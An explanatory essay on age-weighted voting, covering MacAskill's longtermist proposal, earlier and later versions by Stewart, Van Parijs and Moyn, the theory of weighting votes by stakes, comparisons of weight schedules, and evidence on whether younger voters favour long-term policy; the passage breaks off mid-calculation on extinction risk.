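# Age-weighted voting as a way to represent long-term interests

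## The proposal and where it came from

Age-weighted voting is a proposed electoral reform that would make younger people's ballots count for more than older people's. Each person would have a voting weight, the number of ordinary votes their ballot counts for, which would fall with age roughly in line with remaining life expectancy. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill presented a longtermist version in *Age-Weighted Voting* (2019), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good with limited resources. Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-run future is a key moral priority, because so many people may live in it. MacAskill wanted governments to take better care of the distant future.

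### Political short-termism and people who cannot vote

Even if humanity lasts only as long as a typical species, it has hundreds of thousands of years ahead of it. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, Tyler John and William MacAskill estimate that future people will very probably outnumber the living by thousands or millions to one. Governments plan over much shorter periods. Elected officials usually plan two to five years ahead, and cost estimates for laws typically cover between a few years and a decade.

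Political short-termism means giving near-term benefits too much priority over larger benefits further in the future. Some caution about distant benefits is reasonable, because forecasts get worse with distance and a later government may cancel a programme before it produces results. John and MacAskill sort the causes of short-termism into three groups. Some concern knowledge, such as ignorance of what a policy will do in thirty years, or the habit of reacting to vivid dangers and neglecting abstract ones. Others concern motivation. Political actors value a benefit less the longer they must wait for it, which economists call a positive discount rate, and they favour themselves, their families and their communities, who are all alive now. The remaining causes are institutional. Politicians facing re-election want benefits that voters will notice before polling day and burdens that fall afterwards.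 Short budget windows also favour the near term, and voters who doubt that a government will keep its promises have little reason to make sacrifices now for later benefits.

Age-weighted voting addresses only a small part of this list. It changes whose self-interest politicians have to appeal to, but not the length of parliamentary terms, the budget window or the quality of forecasts.

The obvious remedy for most excluded groups is to give them the vote. MacAskill gives the example of nineteenth-century men who wanted to help women. If they had tried to work out for themselves which measures would benefit women in the long run, they would probably have failed badly, whereas campaigning for women's suffrage let women represent their own interests. But people who do not exist yet cannot vote, and nobody can ask them what they want. In a later chapter on the same difficulty, John calls finding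 incentives that would make today's policymakers promote the welfare of future generations a core unsolved problem.

### MacAskill's scheme

MacAskill gets around the obstacle by relying on living voters. Generations overlap, so a 20-year-old will share several decades with people who have not been born yet, and will live with many of the same debts, technologies and environmental damage. If voters tend to favour policies that serve their own remaining years, shifting power from people with ten years left to people with fifty moves policy some distance towards the interests of those who come later. MacAskill claims only that this gives future people "somewhat more weight" relative to present people. He saw the existing system as favouring older people, and increasingly so. The average US senator was 61.8 years old, and projections showed the median age in developed countries rising by three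 to seven years by 2050, and by as much as fifteen in South Korea.

The argument works only if people vote at least partly in their own interest, shifting voting power between age groups changes election results, and policy that suits the next fifty years also tends to suit the next thousand. On the last point, MacAskill initially assumes that longer political horizons help very long-term outcomes only weakly, though he thinks they look more useful against risks from technologies that will mature within the coming decades, such as advanced AI and synthetic biology.

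He offers these weights as a "natural first pass" and says that they could be improved:

| Age | Votes per person |
|---|---|
| 18–27 | 6 |
| 28–37 | 5 |
| 38–47 | 4 |
| 48–57 | 3 |
| 58–67 | 2 |
| 68 and over | 1 |

The weights only loosely track life expectancy. A 25-year-old's vote would count six times as much as a 70-year-old's, but a 68-year-old's and a 95-year-old's would count the same. In a later edit, MacAskill estimated the overall effect in the United States using the age of the effective median voter, which has half of the total voting weight on each side. That age would be 40 instead of 55. By this estimate, people in early middle age would hold the balance of power, rather than people in their twenties.

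MacAskill claims several benefits. Politicians would look further ahead, because the voters they must win over would live longer with the results. Citizens would still have equal lifetime voting power (the sum of a person's voting weights over all the elections of their life), since everyone would pass through the same weights as they age. The people most affected by a policy would have more power over it. People who die young, and so now cast fewer votes than others, would lose less of their lifetime voting power. Future generations would be treated somewhat more fairly, if looking further ahead does lead to better policy. And countries would waste less effort on reversals, like the one Britain would face if the younger voters who opposed leaving the European Union kept that view and later took the country back in.

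The British example depends on a cohort effect, a difference between age groups that comes from when people were born rather than their age. If people instead turn against the Union as they get older, there will be no reversal and so no waste to avoid. The point about costs and benefits draws on the all-affected principle, which holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. In the proportional version of the principle, people should have a say in proportion to their stake, which is how much better or worse off they would be under one option than another. Remaining life expectancy serves as a rough measure of that stake.

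MacAskill opened the post by saying that the idea needed "a lot more investigation before I'd want to endorse it", and he listed basic open questions. He asked whether younger people hold more future-oriented views, whether they would make worse decisions because they are less informed, what would happen if a country tried the scheme, and whether it was just a way of pushing particular political views. The first reactions were mixed. *Age-Weighted Voting?* (2019), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, raised no major objection but predicted little improvement, because voters have little reason to inform themselves, whatever their time horizon. One reader of MacAskill's post suggested an alternative in which people would judge each year whether the policies of ten, twenty or thirty years earlier had been mistakes, and prediction markets would forecast the verdicts on current policy.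 Another listed measures that some governments already use, such as the duty on ministers in Wales to consider the long term, and thought almost all of them would be easier to get adopted and have larger effects than weighted votes.

### What "Longtermist Institutional Reform" recommends

The PhilArchive text of John and MacAskill's joint paper does not mention age-weighted voting, so the common attribution of the idea to that paper is mistaken, at least for that version. The paper appeared first as a working paper of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (John and MacAskill 2020) and then as a chapter of *The Long View* (2021), Cargill and John's collection of essays on policy and philanthropy. The confusion may come from John's *Institutions for Future Generations* (2019), a forum post published a few months after MacAskill's, which cites age-weighted voting as one strategy for improving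 the long-term future and credits MacAskill alone.

In their joint text, John and MacAskill recommend four other reforms. Governments would set up independent research institutes to report on long-term trends and the expected effects of policy, much as the US Office of Technology Assessment did between 1972 and 1995, when it produced about 750 studies. A permanent futures assembly of 50 to 250 citizens, chosen by lottery for terms of about two years, would advise the national government on behalf of future generations. Legislators would have to publish a posterity impact assessment for any bill with significant effects beyond the usual window of two to four years. The fourth reform, which John and MacAskill call speculative, is an upper house of parliament with the sole task of looking after future generations and the power to block bills from the lower house.

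Demeny voting, which gives parents extra votes to cast on behalf of their children, appears further down in a list of possibilities that need more research. It is the closest idea in the text to age-weighted voting, but it differs considerably because age weights would go to every young adult, not only to parents.

The two approaches also rely on different motives. Members of an assembly or an upper house for the future would have the explicit job of attending to later generations, whereas age-weighted voting is meant to benefit those generations as a by-product of young voters' concern for their own lives. One part of the upper house's design uses reasoning similar to that in MacAskill's post. Members' pensions would depend on how their decisions had turned out decades later, so John and MacAskill suggest an age limit to make it likely that members live long enough to receive them.

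### Older arguments against the power of the old

Proposals to weaken the votes of the old predate longtermism and had other purposes. In 1970 Douglas Stewart, a Brandeis professor visiting the University of California, San Diego, published "Disfranchise the Old" in *The New Republic*. According to Philippe Van Parijs's *The Disfranchisement of the Elderly, and Other Attempts to Secure Intergenerational Justice* (1998), Stewart had lost patience with conservative retirees who were moving to Southern California and trying, with Governor Ronald Reagan's help, to impose their values on the university's students. He wanted everyone to lose the vote at retirement or at 70, whichever came first. He wrote that the vote should be a share in the continuing fate of the community, and that the old, "having no future", escape the consequences of their political acts. This is the crudest form of the argument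 from stakes, because it gives people a full vote up to the cut-off and none after it. Stewart also had a low opinion of old people's characters, and *The New Republic*'s 2026 review of Samuel Moyn's book on gerontocracy quotes him on their "greed, cowardice" and resentment.

Van Parijs, a political philosopher, took up the question a generation later. He thought people had by then stopped fearing that the old would impose their values and begun to fear that they would vote themselves too large a share of resources. His standard of justice between generations requires each birth cohort to leave the next one at least as well off, per head, as it was itself. He assumed that industrialised countries were on course to fail this test, through environmental damage and the rising cost of pensions and medical care, and that ageing electorates would block the changes needed to meet it. In Belgium,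 the median age of people entitled to vote was about 41 in 1980 and 45 when he wrote. Forecasts put it at 56 by 2050, nine years below the standard retirement age.

Van Parijs assumed that the fear was justified and asked a more general question: if we know what justice requires, which political institutions would get us closest to it? He named this programme after Rawls and Machiavelli. A theory of justice sets the goal, and institutions must be designed to achieve it with voters as they are. On this view, votes are a means to justice, and a society may redistribute them if that makes outcomes fairer. The old would then need either to hold less power or to use it less selfishly. MacAskill's argument has much the same structure but a different goal. Van Parijs is concerned with justice between each cohort and the next, while longtermists consider everyone who might live over many thousands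 of years. They therefore give far more importance to catastrophes that would leave no next cohort.

### Moyn's revival of the idea

Samuel Moyn, a professor of law and history at Yale, brought weighted votes back into public argument in September 2025 with a short essay, "Voting Our Way Out of Gerontocracy". The essay is now part of Bauer, Issacharoff and colleagues' *Democracy's Challenges* (2026), a collection from New York University's law school. Gerontocracy means rule by the old, and Moyn thinks the age of American politicians matters less than the age of the people who elect them. His New York Times essay *Older Americans Are Hoarding America's Potential* (2026) cites figures from a former Oregon secretary of state that put the median eligible voter at about 48 and the median actual voter at about 52, rising to 55 or 56 outside presidential elections and to 65 in primaries. Moyn describes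 a vicious circle in which young people see a government that does not represent them, don't vote, and so remain unrepresented.

Moyn doubts that the usual remedies are enough. He thinks looser registration rules and a day off for voting would help a little, and a lower voting age would do nothing about eligible voters who abstain. In his 2025 essay, he therefore proposes "some combination of proxy and weighted voting". Unlike supporters of Demeny voting, he does not trust parents to vote in their children's interests, so under his proxy scheme the youngest eligible voters would cast extra votes for children. Young voters could also cast extra votes for members of their own generation who abstain. Moyn adds that a country could make younger people's votes count for more without calling it proxy voting.

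His book *Gerontocracy in America* (2026) goes further and suggests more than one schedule, including cutting a person's vote by a tenth every two years after 65, according to *Old People Aren’t The Problem*, a hostile review in Current Affairs. The New Republic reports that he considers an outright cut-off at 70, as Stewart wanted, too "radioactive" for the United States. His reason for reducing the weight of votes with age is close to Stewart's. In conversation with Yascha Mounk, in *Samuel Moyn on Why Old People Are Ruining America*, he asked whether a democracy should equalise bodies or life expectancy, and suggested a principle on which "your vote should be correlated with how much time you have left". On that conception of equality, one person, one vote gives too much weight to people who will not live under the policies they choose.

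Moyn's subject is how living Americans share power, wealth, jobs and housing. He talks of saving "the future from the old" and complains that ageing electorates neglect education and the climate, but he does not argue as a longtermist. In *The Demographic Revolution Reshaping Who Holds Power, Wealth, and Opportunity*, his summary of the book, he presents the question as one of fairness between generations and says he wants to start a conversation, not end it. The New York Times essay mentions mandatory voting and a lower voting age but not weighted votes.

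His complaints about turnout and time left would justify very different weights. To undo the turnout gap in a presidential year, weights would need to lower the median age of American voters from about 52 to 48. Compulsory voting might do that without weights, which is why David Klemperer recommends it to Moyn in *An egalitarian answer to gerontocracy*. Weighting votes in proportion to the years a person has left would be a much larger change. Even MacAskill's rough version would lower the effective median voter's age to 40.

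## Setting the weights and working out their effect

There is a formal argument for weighting votes by stakes. Suppose a community must choose between options X and Y, and everyone votes for whichever is better for them. If each person's voting weight equals their stake, the option with the larger total benefit to voters always wins. Let *b* be how much better off a person would be under X than under Y, so that *b* is negative for anyone who would do better under Y. Then:

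- Weight for X minus weight for Y = (total gains of those who prefer X) − (total losses of those who prefer Y) = the sum of everyone's *b*.
- So X wins exactly when that sum is above zero, which is when X gives voters more in total than Y does.

Equal votes lack this property because they count a great loss the same as a trivial gain. *Democracy and the Common Good* (Berndt Rasmussen, 2013) gives the example of a pub whose customers vote on whether to show golf or football, whether to pay an entrance fee in return for cheaper drinks, and whether to allow smoking. A third of them desperately want football, another third refuse to pay a fee, and the remaining third are allergic to smoke. On each question, the other two thirds slightly prefer the opposite. The pub therefore shows golf, charges a fee and allows smoking, and nobody comes. If votes were weighted by stakes, each third would win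 the question it cared about most.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), prove a more general version of this result, which also covers societies that give extra importance to benefits for the worst off. The result extends to three or more options if each pair of options has its own set of weights. Some object that anyone able to measure stakes would already know the best option and need no vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that the weights show how much a person has at stake but not which option they favour, which only the vote reveals.

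Two of Brighouse and Fleurbaey's points make the theorem harder to use for age weights. First, a person may care a great deal about A versus B and hardly at all about B versus C, so stakes need separate measurement for each pair, whereas an age schedule gives a person one weight for the whole ballot. Second, they think citizens have comparable stakes in general elections, which makes equal votes acceptable there. At best, weights fixed in advance can match people's average stakes over many decisions. Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, prove a result of this kind for unions of districts. The rule that maximises total expected benefit gives each district's representative a fixed weight and keeps the status quo unless enough weighted votes favour change. Applying this to age groups would require showing that the young have more at stake across political decisions as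 a whole.

### When years left differ from the stake

A voter's stake in a policy is proportional to their remaining years only if the policy affects everyone equally strongly, and by the same amount every year for the rest of their lives. Suppose that, of 100 voters, 35 have 50 years left to live, 30 have 30 years and 35 have 15 years. Policy one gives each member of the youngest group 1 unit of benefit a year for life and takes 1 unit a year from everyone else. Policy two takes 1 unit a year from everyone for 20 years, then gives 1 unit a year to everyone still alive.

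| Group | Years left | Policy one, per person | Policy two, per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 youngest | 50 | +50 | +10 |
| 30 in the middle | 30 | −30 | −10 |
| 35 oldest | 15 | −15 | −15 |
| Total for all 100 | | +325 | −475 |

Policy one loses by 35 to 65 when all votes count equally, but wins by 1,750 to 1,425 when each vote is weighted by the years the voter has left. The weighted result is the right one, because the policy leaves voters 325 units better off in total.

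Policy two also benefits the youngest group and harms the other two, so it wins by the same 1,750 to 1,425, even though it leaves living voters 475 units worse off overall. The weights are wrong for this policy because the oldest voters have the largest stake per person, 15 units against 10 for everyone else, but the lightest votes. If the weights equaled the true stakes, policy two would lose by 350 to 825.

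Only benefits to later people could justify policy two, and the theorem counts benefits to voters alone. The benefits to later people might well be large enough, since a later community of 100 people, each gaining 1 unit a year, would make up the 475 in under five years. But the weighted vote would come out the same if the payments stopped when today's youngest voters died, or if the policy left later generations worse off. A longtermist who supports age weights because of cases like policy two is assuming a link between the interests of the young and those of later people, which the theorem doesn't show.

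Short-lived policies cause a different error. A reader of MacAskill's post imagined a change to income redistribution that took effect when he was 80 and that a new government revoked four years later, when he died. Everyone would have lived under it for four years, yet his vote would have counted least.

Discounting future benefits also narrows the gap between young and old people's stakes. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit of 1 unit a year is worth about 26 units to someone with 50 years left and 12 to someone with 15, so the younger person's stake is 2.2 times as large rather than 3.3. With these values, even policy one does voters more harm than good, with a total harm of about 1,006 against a benefit of 901. Many longtermists would reply that a benefit matters just as much when it comes later. But their weights would then reflect the stakes people ought to recognise, and the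 scheme would still rely on people voting according to the stakes they feel.

### Comparing the schedules

A designer has to choose how steeply and how smoothly the weights fall with age. In 1998 Van Parijs considered several schedules and thought the most consistent would make votes proportional to remaining life expectancy, as if each person held proxy votes for their future selves. For simplicity, he suggested one basic vote plus another for each full 25 years a person can expect to live. The Swiss political scientist Silvano Möckli had proposed a gentler schedule, with 2 votes at age 18 and the weight falling by 1% a year.

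Mark Alan Hughes, an energy-policy scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes the fully proportional version in the Kleinman Center's *One Future, One Vote*. Officials would calculate the remaining life expectancy for each birth year, and everyone born in the same year would have the same weight.

The latest American figures are from *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026). The table below uses them for the two schedules that depend on life expectancy and scales Hughes's weights so that an 80-year-old has one vote.

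| Schedule | Age 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möckli | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Van Parijs | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hughes | 6.4 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| MacAskill | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The weights in MacAskill's age bands are roughly proportional to remaining life expectancy until about age 60. They fall furthest below proportionality for people around 70, who have 16 years left on average, and exceed it for people over 90, who have fewer than five.

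Age bands also make a person's voting weight drop suddenly. Under MacAskill's weights, a person loses a sixth of their voting weight on their 28th birthday and half of it on their 68th, so holding an election a week later could sharply reduce the weight of their ballot. Van Parijs's schedule takes away a third of a person's weight at about 30 and half of the rest at about 58. Hughes's steps are much smaller, about 2% a year at 30 and 4% at 70, and Möckli's are always 1%.

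Schedules tied to life expectancy need regular updating. On the 1994 figures Van Parijs used, Americans would have lost their extra votes at about 27 and 55, three years earlier than on current figures. The published tables also describe an imaginary group of people who face the death rates of 2024 at every age, as Arias and colleagues explain. If death rates keep falling, today's 20-year-olds will live longer than the tables imply.

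The largest jump in any of these schedules comes at 18, when a person goes from no vote to the heaviest vote they will ever have. One reader of the post asked why, by the same logic, toddlers should not get an extreme multiplier. Nobody would accept that, because toddlers have poor judgement, but people do not suddenly gain good judgement at 18 either. MacAskill replied that he would now prefer weights that rise and then fall. The vote might be very weak at 12, grow until 25 and shrink after 35, though he gave no numbers for the weights. This schedule combines two measures, competence for the young and years left for the old, so a designer would have to decide how much of one makes up for a lack of the other. Readers also worried that a scheme this complicated would struggle to win public support.

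### Differences in life expectancy within an age group

If years left are what matters, sex, race, education and income are relevant as well as age, because they also predict how long people will live. At 25, American women can expect 57.3 more years and men 52.7, according to Arias and colleagues. At 20, Asian women can expect 68.2 more years, Black men 52.9, and American Indian and Alaska Native men 49.3. The gap in life expectancy between more and less educated Americans grew from under three years in the early 1980s to seven in 2000.

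Applied to individuals, the principle would give the least weight to votes from the groups that die youngest. Van Parijs calculated the effect using the 1994 figures. Women would have had one more vote than men between the ages of 24 and 30 and again between 52 and 57. Graduates would have had extra votes because they live longer. Black men would never have had three votes, because at voting age they could already expect to live less than 50 more years. On the 2024 tables, Black men would keep the third vote until about 23, white men until about 28 and Asian women until about 38. Van Parijs found the racial result unacceptable and concluded that weights should fall at the same pace regardless of sex, race or education.

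Hughes also uses the national average, so a 40-year-old Black man, who has 35.4 years left on average, would get a weight based on 41.0 years. The Kleinman Center article presents this as an advantage, because men, Black people and poor people vote less often than others and the extra weight might encourage them to vote. But if a designer raises the weights of people who die early because of poverty or discrimination in order to be fair, the weights are no longer strictly proportional to stakes, and the theorem no longer guarantees the result.

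### What happens to the median voter

The usual way to sum up a schedule's effect is to find the effective median voter. This relies on the median voter theorem, which places policies on a line, such as from low to high spending on flood defences. Each voter has a favourite point and likes a policy less the further it lies from that point, a condition called single-peaked preferences. The median voter's favourite then beats every other policy in a two-way vote. The median voter and everyone who wants more will prefer it to any lower policy, and they make up at least half of the electorate. The same reasoning applies in reverse to any higher policy. Two parties that care only about winning will therefore move towards the median. With unequal votes, the winner is the weighted median, a result that *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* applies to councils of representatives.

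MacAskill estimates that the scheme would lower the effective median age from 55 to 40, and credits the estimate to Zach Groff, who had discussed the idea with him. The post also gives the median American voter's age as 47.5, without explaining the difference. The 47.5 figure is probably the median for people entitled to vote and 55 the median for people who do, which would fit the gap in Moyn's figures. The drop to 40 is 15 years if measured from 55, but only 7.5 if measured from 47.5.

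The 2024 life tables allow a check, though they describe a population with the same number of births every year, 2024 death rates and no migration, which only roughly matches the United States. The check also has to account for turnout. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *2024 Presidential Election Voting and Registration Tables Now Available* (2025), 65.3% of voting-age citizens voted in 2024, and the Pew Research Center found that older people again voted at higher rates than younger ones. The right-hand column below uses illustrative turnout rates, starting at 50% for people aged 18 to 27 and rising by five points with each of MacAskill's bands to 75% from age 68 onwards. These average 63%, slightly below the real figure.

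| Schedule | Effective median age, equal turnout | Effective median age, turnout rising with age |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 49 | 53 |
| Möckli | 44 | 48 |
| Van Parijs | 40 | 44 |
| Hughes | 37 | 40 |
| MacAskill | 37 | 40 |

Groff's figure of 40 is about right. MacAskill's simple bands also produce almost the same median as exact life expectancy, so weighting by birth year does little beyond smoothing the steps between ages. Möckli's weights, the mildest of the four, would lower the median about as much as equal turnout across age groups, which would bring it from 53 to 49 without any weights.

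Weights would probably also change turnout. MacAskill expects young people to vote more if their votes count for more, which he thinks could bring the median a little below 40. If turnout became equal across ages, the median would be 37. If the pattern reversed completely, with 75% of the youngest band voting and 50% of the oldest, the median would be about 35. One reader expected older people to vote less, withdraw from political debate and so become less informed. Hughes predicts higher turnout at every age, because people would want to use their vote before its weight fell, but the Kleinman Center article offers no evidence for this.

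Electorates with the same median age can distribute voting weight very differently. Friedrich Hayek once proposed a legislature whose members would be 40-year-olds chosen each year by other 40-year-olds. Van Parijs points out that this too would fix the median at 40, with an electorate that looks nothing like MacAskill's. Under MacAskill's scheme, on the same turnout assumption, people aged 18 to 27 would go from 13% of the voting weight to 25%, and people aged 68 and over from 27% to 9%. A reader of the post predicted that politicians would court younger voters with promises such as cancelling student debt.

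The theorem is also about the person with the median opinion, who is the person of median age only if opinions line up by age, and they usually don't. Suppose support for a measure falls by four points with each age band, from 60% among the youngest to 40% among the oldest. Under MacAskill's weights, support in a referendum would rise from 48.4% to 52.4%. That four-point swing is enough to decide a close vote, but it is small compared with the 20-point gap between young and old. Preferences may also vary along several dimensions at once, and courts or upper houses can block what the median voter wants. The reader who raised these doubts thought anyone who wants 40-year-olds to have more influence should simply give them more votes.

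### Would weighting reduce policy reversals?

In MacAskill's example of Britain and the European Union, weighted votes would have let the longer-lived majority settle the matter once.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that weighting only moves the reversal earlier. If generations disagree, policy has to change at some point as one replaces another. With equal votes it changes when the younger generation reaches middle age, and with weighted votes when that generation is between 18 and 37. In the British case, the reversal would have come in the previous 20 years instead of the next 20, and it would have been just as large. He also expected more reversals overall, because equal votes average the views of several generations, while age weights concentrate power in one generation and replace it completely every 20 years.

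The numbers support the direction of his claim, though "completely" is too strong. Everyone who will be between 18 and 37 in 20 years' time is too young to vote today. On the turnout figures used above, they would then hold 27% of the voting weight under equal votes and 47% under MacAskill's scheme. With almost half the weight held by new voters after 20 years, the electorate would follow generational changes of opinion faster, including those that later generations reverse.

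MacAskill accepted that his post "overstates the case" but kept part of the argument. When people of 60 and 30 disagree, a country can foresee and avoid the reversal, but it can't do this for disagreements between today's 30-year-olds and today's infants, because nobody knows what the infants will think. He added that people might change their minds predictably as they age. Young people do not yet know whether they will be rich, disabled or in prison, so self-interested young people should favour more insurance against bad luck than older people who know how their lives turned out. Giving young people's votes more weight would hold people to the choice they made before they knew.

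Even foreseeable reversals may never happen. Another reader noted that once Britain had left the EU, it would already have borne the costs of leaving, and the cost of rejoining would become a reason to stay out. The reader added that Norway, Iceland and Switzerland had become less likely to join over time. Young people don't always vote for continuity either. In Scotland's independence referendum, they were more likely than older voters to want to leave the United Kingdom, so age weights would have made independence more likely.

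## Testing whether younger voters would protect the long term

Age-weighted voting would make policy more long-term only if younger voters choose policies with later benefits. John explains in *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?* (2023) why many people expect them to. Young people have more of their own lives ahead of them to protect, younger friends and families, and more plans that depend on the coming decades.

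MacAskill credits the philosopher Christian Tarsney with an argument for the opposite view. Someone voting on their deathbed gains nothing from any policy, so only moral concerns are left to guide their vote. Older people have less at stake personally, so they might think more about others, including future generations. One reader of the post objected that dying people still favour their own families, which most of us would call self-interest. Another reader and a colleague, David Moss, had asked about 500 people whether it was better to save one person now or various numbers of people, up to a million, 500 years from now. Older respondents gave the future much less moral weight. The survey was still unpublished, but it counts against the deathbed argument.

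### Patience with money

Researchers usually measure patience by offering people a smaller sum soon or a larger sum later and calculating a discount rate from their choices. If the assumption behind age weights is right, discount rates should rise with age, because older people are more likely to die before the larger sum arrives. Some economists instead expect a U shape, with the young impatient because they lack self-control and the old impatient because they have little time left. In that case, the middle-aged would be the most patient and should get the extra votes.

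John's review supports neither prediction. He cites five studies in which discount rates rose with age, six in which they fell and three that found no relationship. The results conflict just as much if he leaves out the small studies or counts only American ones. *Aging and Economic Preferences* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of 50 articles, with about 115,000 participants. The correlation between age and discounting was −0.04, so older people were very slightly more patient. Age would explain less than 0.2% of the variation between people, and Bagaïni and colleagues consider the effect trivial.

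MacAskill thinks these studies have little bearing on politics because the delays are short, 90 days in one and up to six months in another. Over a few months, impulsiveness matters more than the risk of dying. He would bet that a 21-year-old is more likely than a 60-year-old to prefer $100 in 40 years to $10 in a month. His criticism is fair, since many of the studies John reviewed cover less than a year, but the longer ones don't support the assumption either. John found three with delays of at least ten years, and their results conflict. More recently, *Age Differences in the Temporal Patterns of Self-Continuity and Temporal Discounting* (Lu and Loeckenhoff, 2024) tested 461 Americans aged 18 to 96 with delays of up to ten years, still far short of MacAskill's 40, and found that older people discounted less steeply.

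Choices about money may also be a poor guide to votes. John notes that people vote for taxes to pay for green energy without buying it for their own homes, and vote to ban products they regularly buy.

### Experiments with delayed public benefits

Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, tested political choices directly, with 1,213 Americans of voting age. Participants read that Social Security, the public pension programme, would run short of money and that the government would then have to raise taxes and cut benefits. A reform would prevent this through a smaller tax rise and benefit cut now. In the first wave, reported in *Does Timing Matter?* (2008), most participants read either that the later tax rise and benefit cut would each be "much larger" than the reform's costs or that each would be $300 a year. Some participants read that the crisis was 5 years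 away and others that it was 40 years away.

Support was nearly 20% higher when the benefits were 5 years away, according to Jacobs and Matthews's own summary, *Far-sighted policymaking is hard* (2013). But older people did not react to the delay any more strongly than younger people, and few participants seemed to worry that they would die before the benefits arrived. The main problem was that people doubted the benefits would arrive, since the plan might fail or later politicians might spend the money on something else. Only participants with little trust in government minded the delay. Telling people that the reform was simple to carry out made the delay matter less.

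The experiment has a limitation that matters for age weights. American life expectancy was 78, so people over about 40 could not expect to benefit from a reform that paid off in 40 years. As Jacobs and Matthews point out, self-interest gives no reason to expect a 45-year-old and a 75-year-old to differ in that version. Self-interest should still have made people in their twenties more supportive than everyone else.

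In *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, Barnfield (2024) tested whether people especially want benefits that arrive before they die. In April 2023, 2,405 people in the United Kingdom each made eight choices between pairs of imaginary policies for saving British lives. The policies differed in cost, subject, number of lives saved and delay. If people cared mainly about their own lifetimes, support should have dropped sharply once the delay extended beyond their expected death and changed little after that.

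| Age group | Drop in support across expected end of life | Drop in support from a 65-year to a 100-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | 4 points (50 to 65 years) | 12 points |
| 35–54 | 7 points (30 to 50 years) | 10 points |
| 55 and over | 10 points (10 to 30 years) | 8 points |

The last column covers a longer interval, so the drops there should be somewhat larger. But people over 55 lost almost as much interest between 30 and 50 years as between 10 and 30, even though they expected to be dead by year 30. All three age groups simply preferred earlier benefits. They also cared more about the size of a benefit than its timing, and much preferred saving 100,000 lives in the far future to saving 500 within their lifetimes. Parents answered the same way as people without children.

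This is the most direct evidence against the assumption, though it comes from one country and concerns policies described in very general terms. Barnfield suggests that people might pay more attention to their own lifespan when a policy affects them personally, as a pension reform or a carbon tax would.

### Votes in Swiss referendums

The best evidence for the assumption comes from real votes. In *The Generation Gap in Direct Democracy*, Ahlfeldt, Maennig and Mueller (2018) used surveys taken after 305 Swiss national referendums between 1981 and 2017, with 177,851 recorded votes. After adjusting for voters' other characteristics, they found that a 20-year-old was about ten percentage points more likely than an 80-year-old to vote for the environment, or 18% more likely in relative terms. John gives the ten-point gap as 10 per cent. The gap was more than 15 points on policies aimed at particular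 age groups, such as family allowances and the retirement age.

A permanent scheme needs these gaps to come from ageing, because gaps that come from birth year could shrink or reverse as today's young people grow old. Ahlfeldt and colleagues tested this by ranking birth cohorts in each period from the most left-wing to the most right-wing. If only age mattered, every cohort would start at the left-wing end and move one place to the right each year as a new cohort came in behind it. The actual movement averaged 0.62 places a year, so ageing seems to matter a good deal, but so does birth year. People born in the late 1950s were further left than people born in the late 1930s, by a margin equal to the effect of 32 years of ageing.

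John objects that most of these referendums set the present needs of one age group against those of another. Working people want better unemployment benefits because they could lose their jobs soon, so their support isn't evidence of how far ahead they look. *The generation gap in direct democracy* (Ahlfeldt, Maennig and Mueller, 2022), the published version of the study, partly accepts this distinction. It separates measures that favour the young now, such as a lower retirement age, from measures that favour all generations later, such as environmental protection, and reports that young voters are more likely to support both. But only 48 of the 305 referendums in the 2018 version were in the environmental group, and 25 of those were about transport.

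Readers of MacAskill's post also questioned whether researchers were right about which votes are far-sighted. Older people are more supportive of nuclear power, which is expensive to build but then supplies low-carbon electricity for decades. In a related study of a vote on a new railway station in Stuttgart, Ahlfeldt and his co-authors attributed older voters' opposition to their having less time left to benefit from the station. The project later ran far over budget and behind schedule. One reader suggested that older voters had learned to distrust official estimates, and noted that more educated voters had also opposed the station.

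Even taken at face value, a ten-point gap between 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds would not change many referendum results. If support falls evenly with age and turnout is as assumed earlier for the United States, MacAskill's weights would add a little under two points to the environmental side, which could decide a close vote. Ahlfeldt and colleagues estimate that at least five of the 97 Swiss referendums since 2004 would have gone the other way if the population had kept its 1981 age structure.

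Young people's priorities can also change much faster than they age. The Environmental Voter Project's *Gray is the New Green* (2025) estimates that 7.7% of American voters aged 18 to 34 were likely to put climate or the environment first in 2025, down from 29.7% in a study of 18 states two years earlier. People over 65 made up 34.3% of the voters with that priority and people under 35 only 18.8%. These are a campaign group's estimates, and the older group's share partly reflects how many older voters there are, but ageing cannot explain such a steep fall among young voters in two years.

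John concludes that giving young people extra votes is "not a robust way" to reduce political short-termism. He accepts that a small rise in support for green policy could matter in some countries, and that a particular generation of young people might be unusually far-sighted, but neither possibility is a reliable basis for a permanent voting rule.

### Comparing 40-year-olds with 55-year-olds

When a reader cited studies in which young people were less patient, MacAskill replied that the weights would lower the effective median voter's age only from 55 to 40. The relevant comparison is therefore between 40-year-olds and 55-year-olds, not between 20-year-olds and people in their sixties or older.

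This addresses the worry that impulsive young people would take over, but it also reduces the expected benefit. If the ten-point environmental gap in Switzerland were spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 80, the 15 years from 40 to 55 would account for 2.5 points. The real difference is probably smaller, because Ahlfeldt and colleagues found that attitudes change fastest around retirement. The review *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* cites a study in which people aged 41 to 50 discounted the future less than both younger and older adults. If that is right, a median voter aged 45 would be better than one aged 55, but lowering the median age to 40 might go too far.

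### Risks from AI and biotechnology

MacAskill expects longer horizons to do little for the very long term in general, but more against risks from advanced AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms. He supports this with a calculation of what Americans should pay to reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, counting only the value they place on their own lives. US estimates of the value of preventing one death range from $3 million to $9 million. At the low end:

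- 0.1% × 350 million people = 350,000 expected deaths avoided
- 350,000 × $3 million = about $1 trillion

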